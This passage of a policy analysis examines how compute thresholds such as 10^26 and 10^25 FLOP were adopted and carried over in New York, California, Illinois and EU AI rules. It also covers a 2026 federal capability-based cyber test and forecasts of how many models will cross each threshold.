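New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, but two law firms describe its second test differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives it as more than $100 million in compute costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups New York with California and Illinois and describes a revenue test of $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine refers to the act as amended, so Skadden may have been describing the earlier version. If so, New York first paired 10^26 with a compute-cost test, as SB 1047 did, and later with a revenue test, as SB 53 did.

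Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main new requirement is that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that the legislature "largely modeled" the law on those of California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine found the definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical in all three states.

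Illinois's SB 315 uses a phrase that federal officials had written as a stopgap almost three years earlier, in section 4.2(b) of Biden's order. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that SB 315 covers foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A drafter starting from the research papers or from the EU's law would have had no reason to include integer operations.

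In 2023 and 2024, the 10^26 threshold was attractive because it excluded every known model, and Wiener defended it on exactly that ground. By the time Illinois adopted it, "only a handful" of models exceeded it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators there were regulating the strongest models already in use, much as EU negotiators had done with 10^25. The states used 10^26 even though the original reason for it no longer applied, which is strong evidence that they chose it for convenience.

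Later lawmakers had good reasons to keep 10^26. A company that sells nationwide would rather apply one definition in three states than argue about three, and a legislature that picks a new figure must defend it against people who know more about computing. These reasons do little to explain why anyone chose 10^26 in 2023.

### A federal test based on capability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials were to decide what score, rather than what amount of training compute, makes a model a "covered frontier model".

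The Record linked the order to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Developers may voluntarily let the government examine a covered model within 30 days of its public release, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing system or any compulsory clearance. An earlier draft, which the White House abandoned in May, would have allowed 90 days.

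The new test is close to the direct test of capability that US and EU drafters wanted in 2023 but did not know how to write. Unlike training compute, though, a model's score is hard for a developer to predict before training, because the standards for the evaluations were still classified in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The test also covers only cyber ability, while the Biden order's reporting duty extended to biological weapons and models that evade human control.

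The change makes it more plausible that officials in 2023 used compute as a substitute for tests they lacked. It is weaker evidence about Biden's drafters, since a different administration made the change for its own reasons.

State thresholds might not last either. Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft bill, released the same week as the order, would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The final text would determine whether those include the three laws with a 10^26 threshold.

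### How many models are above each line

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning counted, from Epoch AI's estimates, about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. They then forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

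They started with the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed estimate of 3.4 and the historical growth of 6.3 in training compute, with three times as much weight on the 3.4. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, based on 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

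Historically, each tenfold size class of models has received between 8 and 12.6 times as much total compute as the class below it. If a class gets about ten times the compute and each of its models needs ten times as much, it contains about as many models as the class below. A fixed threshold therefore covers more classes as the largest models grow, and the number of models above it grows faster each year. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model, it covers the same share of the range every year. Kumar and Manning estimated that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no clear upward trend.

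The forecast could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many models the laws will cover. Epoch AI's data include only notable models, so the count probably misses some, particularly smaller ones. But some of the models it includes are available only in China or generate only images, and European rules may not apply to them. Companies that modify a covered model could also become responsible for it, which would add to the total.

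Counts since then are rougher. In the summer of 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that a "handful" of models were above 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections are broadly in line with Kumar and Manning's median of 81 for the end of 2028. But leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the true number of models above 10^26 could be much higher than the known handful.

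### Europe's threshold after DeepSeek

The European Commission has left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, but it has done more recalculating than any American body except the export bureau. Its July 2025 guidelines set a 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and a separate one for modifications. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know that total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

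One third is a high threshold, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. The US export rule used a quarter, or a fixed amount of compute, for much the same purpose. Both fractions look like rough judgments about when an adapted model becomes a new one.

Pressure to change the main threshold began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that each token passes through 37 billion of the parameters in its V3 model and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula for language models,

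6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the European threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, named two problems in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Large numbers of models were probably above 10^25, and DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less. He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission's own research centre was already studying how to classify models.

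His two problems call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold would shorten the list of covered models, which Pinsent Masons thought would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape. Lowering it would bring in models like DeepSeek's, along with many weaker ones trained less efficiently. The Commission can designate individual models below 10^25 without changing the threshold, but it would have to justify each designation.

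Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023 used the same number. In April 2025 the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to two. By the end of 2028, on Kumar and Manning's median projections, it would cut the number only from 165 to 81. The periodic review is the more important half of the proposal, because a single increase would soon lose much of its effect.

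In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. He also saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable, since companies that have prepared for one threshold will not welcome another just as enforcement begins.

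The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it remains so in October. The Commission can amend the figure but has no published method for recalculating it. It could update the 10^23 figure by repeating the calculation behind it with a newer list of small models. Nobody has published an equivalent calculation for 10^25, so advocates of higher and lower thresholds can both claim to be restoring what the negotiators intended.
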